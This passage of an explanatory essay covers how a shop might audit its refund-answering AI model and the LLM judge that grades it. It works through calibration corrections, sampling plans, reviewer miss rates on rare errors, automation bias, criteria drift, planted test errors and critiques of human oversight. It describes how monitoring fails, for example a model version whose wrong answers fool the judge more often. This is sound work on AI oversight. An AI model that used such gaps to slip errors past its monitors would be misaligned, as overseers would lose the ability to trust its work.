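The shop may hope to reuse its calibration sample when it updates the assistant. Suppose again that a new version is right only 80% of the time, and that the judge's error rates stay the same. With the old sample, the correction still gives 80%, but prediction-powered inference would give about 87%, because it starts from the 90% that people measured for the old version.

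The best argument for the correction is its accuracy when the calibration sample and the test contain different shares of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that uses graded scores from the judge instead of a simple pass or fail. The graded method normally needs fewer human marks, but when the shares differed, its estimates were wrong by up to 14 points, while the correction was wrong by less than one point on average.

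The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. A new version of the assistant might state wrong deadlines more convincingly, so that the judge passes 50% of them instead of 40%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 89% with that version, the judge passes about 90% of its answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives 91%, which makes the small decline look like an improvement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem with real models. It compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using one set of judge error rates to correct both models' scores. In one comparison, the corrected scores confidently favoured the worse model. The difference between a judge's true-pass and false-pass rates depended heavily on which model's answers it was marking. For one judge, the difference was 0.09 with one model and 0.38 with the other.

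Fiedler recommends measuring this difference separately for each model before sharing a calibration sample between them. That requires human marks for each model, so sharing the sample saves much less work. It is simpler for the shop to mark a new random sample after every release.

### A reading plan for the shop

A sensible plan combines random reading, which measures the overall error rate and gives every kind of fault some chance of being found, with targeted reading, which finds suspected faults quickly. If staff read 50 conversations a week, they could choose 25 at random from all conversations and 25 at random from refund conversations. They would then have an 89% chance each week of finding the wrong deadline. An equally common fault somewhere unexpected, such as the promise of free repairs, would take about 10.5 weeks to find on average. If staff chose all 50 at random from all conversations,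 each fault would take about 5.5 weeks to find on average.

In nine weeks, the refund part would supply the 225 conversations needed for a standard error of 2 points, if the assistant did not change during that time. Staff should move the targeted part to other subjects from time to time, and add conversations that led to complaints or that the judge marked inconsistently. They should leave those additions out of the error rate, because the additions were chosen for signs of trouble.

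After a release, the shop needs results sooner. It could first give the new version to 5% of customers and read more of their conversations. This group would produce too few complaints to be useful, but it is large enough for an audit. The chance of finding a fault depends on the share of conversations it affects, not on how many conversations there are. Reading 36 of the group's 250 weekly refund conversations still gives about a 95% chance of finding the wrong deadline.

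To look for unsuspected faults as well, staff could read 373 of the group's conversations at random, which takes about 12 hours. This gives a 95% chance of finding any given fault that affects at least 1% of conversations, if readers catch 80% of its occurrences. If the release is important enough to measure precisely, staff can also mark 225 refund conversations over the following weeks. These can serve as a new calibration sample, but only about 22 will contain a wrong deadline, so the estimate of the judge's catch rate will have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

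The shop could not afford a random sample large enough to reliably find very rare faults in unexpected places. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one conversation in 10,000, staff would have to read about 37,400 randomly chosen conversations, which would take 1,250 hours. For such faults, the shop would have to rely on complaints and automated searches, and have people check what these turn up.

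## How reliable human reviewers are

The reading plan assumes that staff catch 80% of the wrong deadlines they read, but nobody at the shop has measured this. If they caught only 40%, the weekly chance of finding the fault in 50 random conversations would fall from 18% to just under 10%. Even experts can be inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected fixes that their own projects had already merged.

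### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree because the policy is unclear or because they want different things from the assistant. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days from delivery, but the policy doesn't say when the 30 days start. Two competent reviewers could mark that conversation differently, and one more sentence in the policy would settle the matter. A more detailed policy may not help if they disagree about whether a curt but accurate refusal is a failure.

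Other disagreements arise because one reader is wrong. A new employee may approve a wrong date for a gift because she has never heard of the gift rule. Someone who knows the rule may approve the same date because she is tired and on her fiftieth conversation of the afternoon. Training would help the new employee, and shorter sessions would help her colleague. Readers can also miss failures because some transcripts, like those from the Hugging Face attack, are too long for anyone to read in full.

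For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends giving one expert the final say on quality. If a company needs several reviewers, they should mark the same cases separately before discussing them. They then work out which instruction caused each disagreement, rewrite it and mark the affected cases again. The expert settles any remaining disagreements.

Using a single expert avoids arguments between reviewers, but it makes her mistakes harder to see because nobody else's marks can be compared with hers. A second person should therefore mark at least some of the same conversations.

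Experts can agree well when they have clear criteria, although agreement does not prove that they are right. In a study by Ajmal M. and colleagues, the clinicians who scored AI diagnoses had an intraclass correlation of 0.802, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The same study shows that a well-written answer can be wrong. When the researchers removed the most informative clues from the cases, the average score for diagnosis fell to 0.453 out of 1, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.881 for communication. In one case, another model's reasoning contained signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer named a blockage in the small intestine. The automated judges gave the diagnosis full marks, but the clinicians gave it zero.

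The clinicians identified the correct diagnosis for each case beforehand, and they scored clarity and correctness separately. A reviewer without a reference answer has a harder job, and the study did not measure how often fluent writing misled people. The shop can make the job easier by showing the order date and refund policy beside each reply, so that the reviewer can check the date instead of judging the reply by how confident it sounds.

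### Rare failures are easier to miss

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people looking for something rare often fail to see it. The researchers were interested in tasks such as finding knives in luggage or tumours in breast scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

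Even rarer targets can be much harder to find. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, according to *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same amount.

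In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people can still distinguish them from other things about as well, but need more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect of rarity may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

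The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone reading the refund assistant's conversations gets little such feedback, so she may be less affected than people in the laboratory.

But she may expect errors to be rare for other reasons. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. The students got no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but the researchers told them how common the cancerous cells were. When cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Staff who know that the assistant is right in 99.5% of conversations might also become too willing to pass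 a doubtful one.

A majority vote made the students' results worse. If each of three independent people catches a failure with probability c, the chance that at least two catch it is

c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

When reviewers work independently and each catches less than half of the errors, a majority vote of three catches fewer than a single reviewer does. If each catches 40%, the majority catches only 35%, while investigating anything flagged by at least one reviewer would catch 78%. The second rule produces more false alarms, but the shop can check a few extra refund dates.

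These percentages don't transfer directly to the refund assistant. A person scans an image for a target, but has to read and understand a conversation. There is also little direct evidence on how rarity affects people who review AI transcripts. Epping and colleagues come closest, because they also ran an experiment on a working platform where people label medical images for AI developers, but those people weren't checking an AI system's work.

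### Remedies for rare-target misses

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a target often knew it was present but had responded too quickly, and that they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to drifting attention. An undo button and short reading sessions are easy precautions against these errors.

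Wolfe and several co-authors later tried seven other remedies for missed rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

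In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with a T and gave feedback only on those, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. In a later version with two possible target letters, the added displays raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

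The benefit depended on which letter the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, people became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter they had seen most often. If the shop plants only wrong refund dates, its staff may become better at spotting those but no better at noticing a false promise of free repairs.

Airports already do something similar. Security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners when they have found one, and records their performance. Many countries require this software for training and monitoring.

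The field experiment by Epping and colleagues also supports this approach. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, but the researchers varied their share among images with known answers, on which people received feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was 50% instead of 20%. They also missed fewer when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The shop could similarly let readers mark a conversation as doubtful and have someone else check it, instead of making them pass or fail every uncertain case.

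### Reading after the judge has given its verdict

People also tend to rely on an automated verdict they have seen, which researchers call *automation bias*. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to mention, and they sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

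This could badly weaken an audit of a model judge. The refund judge passes 200 wrong deadlines a week. A reader who marked all of these conversations independently and caught 80% of the errors would find 160. If she checked only half of the conversations and accepted the judge's pass on the rest, she would find 80. If she accepted every pass, she would find none, although the shop's records would show that a person had reviewed every conversation.

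The simplest protection is to hide the judge's verdict until the reader has recorded her own. She can then read the judge's explanation and change her verdict if it mentions something she overlooked. The shop should keep both of her verdicts but use only the first to measure the judge. It should also mix flagged and unflagged conversations, because a reader whose queue contains only flagged ones already knows the judge's verdict.

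The flight experiment involved instruments rather than transcripts, and there is little direct evidence on people who audit model judges. The shop could measure how seeing the judge's verdict affects its own readers by showing the verdict for a random half of the conversations and hiding it for the rest. Each half would need to include some wrong deadlines that the judge had passed. With 20 of these in each half, the shop would usually notice if seeing the verdict reduced its readers' catch rate from 80% to 40%, but it could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points.

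### Standards that change during the reading

A reviewer's idea of what counts as a failure can change as they read outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of people who build products with language models. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

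At the shop, a reader might begin by passing every reply that gives the ordinary deadline correctly. After 40 conversations, she notices that the assistant never asks whether the item was a gift, and she starts marking this as a failure. She found this better standard only by reading the conversations, but she marked the first 40 by the old one, so the failure rate appears to jump halfway through the sample.

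The shop can keep the discovery and remove the error by marking the first 40 conversations again. If the reader is comparing two versions of the assistant, she should read their replies in shuffled order, without knowing which version wrote each one. Otherwise, she may judge the second version more harshly because she read it later. She could also mark ten early conversations again at the end, without looking at her original marks. Any differences would show how much her standard had changed or how inconsistent she was.

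Reviewers can also broaden what they count as a failure when obvious failures become rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale, such as dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people without feedback began to call more of the purplish ones blue. In visual search, by contrast, people usually become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare.

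How a reviewer's standards change as faults become rarer may depend on the type of fault. A date is either right or wrong, so reviewers have little room to widen their definition of an error. "Unhelpful tone" has no clear boundary, so reviewers may start to object to milder cases as the assistant improves. The measured failure rate could then stay the same even though customers are getting better replies. In the few applied search tasks that researchers have tested without feedback, people's standards mostly did not shift reliably in either direction.

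To track progress over several months, the shop could keep a set of old conversations with agreed marks and slip some into each new batch. If reviewers start failing replies they used to pass, their standard has changed.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The most direct way to measure a reader's catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reader finds. The shop could copy real conversations in which the assistant gave the right deadline, change the date in each copy, and mix the copies in with the conversations that staff are due to read. If a reader finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 70%.

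Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%, so she could be a mediocre reader or a very good one. At two planted cases a week, the shop would need ten weeks to collect even this much evidence. It should also check how often she fails correct replies, because a reader who flagged everything would find all 20.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. If someone changes "30 days" to "300 days", almost any reader will notice, and the estimate will be too high. An edited reply might also contradict a later message in the same conversation, which would reveal the edit. Using real failures that staff have already confirmed avoids these problems, provided the reader has not seen them before.

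Planting errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure, since Becker and colleagues found that planted targets improve detection. If the shop plants errors for ten weeks and then stops, its readers may become less alert and may no longer catch 70% of errors. It is better to keep planting a few errors of different kinds. Staff need to exclude these when calculating the assistant's error rate, and the shop needs to keep them away from customers and out of the data used to improve the assistant.

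### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

When two people read the same conversations separately, the overlap between the failures they find gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose that one reader finds 12 failures, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6, or 16 different failures. The first reader found six of the second reader's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all failures. If her 12 finds are 60% of the total, the total is

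12 / 0.6 = 20.

About four failures therefore remain undiscovered. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. With seven shared failures instead of six, the estimated total would be about 17, and with five it would be 24.

The calculation assumes that one reader's chance of finding a failure does not depend on whether the other found it. This assumption usually fails because some errors are easier to see than others. Both readers find the obvious ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, there might be ten more errors involving the gift rule, which neither reader knows. The true total would then be 30, but the estimate would still be 20.

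The estimate can also be too high. If one reader concentrates on dates and the other on tone, they will find few of the same failures, even if together they catch almost all of them. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two readers rarely report the same one, so someone has to confirm each failure before the shop does the calculation.

The independence assumption is more plausible for lapses of attention than for lack of knowledge. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that in simple letter searches, missing a target once tended not to change a person's chance of missing it when the same display appeared again. To avoid shared gaps in knowledge, the shop should choose a second reader with different experience, such as someone who handles returned gifts.

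### How reviewers' mistakes distort the judge's error rates

Developers measure model judges against human reviewers' marks, so reviewers' mistakes can make a judge look better or worse than it is. Choi and colleagues extend their formulas to cover human reviewers who also make errors at some rate.

Suppose that staff mark 1,000 refund conversations to check the judge that catches 60% of wrong deadlines and passes 98% of correct ones. Staff catch 80% of the wrong deadlines but fail 5% of the correct ones. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, the results are as follows.

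| Deadline given | Conversations | Failed by staff | Failed by both staff and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 80 | 48 |
| Correct | 900 | 45 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 49 |

If the shop treats the staff's marks as the truth, the judge appears to catch 49 of 125 failures, or 39%, when its real catch rate is 60%. Most of the difference comes from the 45 correct replies that staff failed by mistake, because the judge's passes on them are counted as missed failures. The estimate of its true-pass rate falls only slightly, from 98% to about 97%.

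If the shop knows its staff's error rates, it can correct their pass rate in the same way as a judge's. Staff passed 875 of the 1,000 conversations. They pass 95% of correct deadlines and 20% of wrong ones, so the true share of correct deadlines is

(0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 90%.

The shop can then find the judge's error rates. Write x for the number of correct deadlines the judge passed and y for the number of wrong ones. The judge passed 922 conversations in all, and staff passed 846 of the same 922, which gives two equations:

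x + y = 922

0.95x + 0.20y = 846.

The solution is about x = 882 and y = 40, so the judge passed about 40 of the 100 wrong deadlines and caught about 60%.

This correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, which is often doubtful. Suppose that staff raise no false alarms but miss 20 wrong deadlines, and that the judge misses the same 20. If the judge caught 60 of the 80 failures that staff found, it would seem to have caught 75%, when it really caught 60 of 100. Shared mistakes like these make a judge look better than it is, although staff false alarms that the judge doesn't share make it look worse. If a reviewer simply copies the judge's verdicts, the two never disagree and the judge appears to make no mistakes.

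Marking mistakes also increase the number of conversations staff have to read. For a standard error of 2 points, the shop needs these staff to mark 486 conversations instead of 225, even if it knows their error rates exactly. In practice it also has to estimate those rates, using cases where several experts have settled the right answer. Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows how reliable the human markers are, one mark per answer is generally not enough to determine a system's true accuracy.

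### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee automated decisions by governments. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it lets agencies adopt faulty systems while appearing to have dealt with the risk. It can also shift the blame for a mistake to the employee who was supposed to catch it.

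Human checks fail in ways that fit his argument. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 passed several human code reviews. If the shop announces that staff regularly review its assistant's work, customers may trust the refund dates more, even if the reviewers catch hardly any errors.

Green does not rule out a role for people, but he wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works before they rely on either. A blind audit with planted failures answers part of his objection, because it provides evidence of whether the oversight works. A shop that knows its reviewers catch 70% of wrong deadlines can plan for the 30% they miss, and one that finds they catch 20% can stop presenting the review as a safeguard.

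Many of the policies he studied also differ from a periodic audit because they put a person in charge of individual decisions, often while showing her the algorithm's recommendation. An auditor who reads a sample without seeing the automated verdict has more time for each case and less temptation to defer. But she may still lack the power to change anything, and even if she catches errors reliably, the shop has to decide separately whether software should answer refund questions at all.
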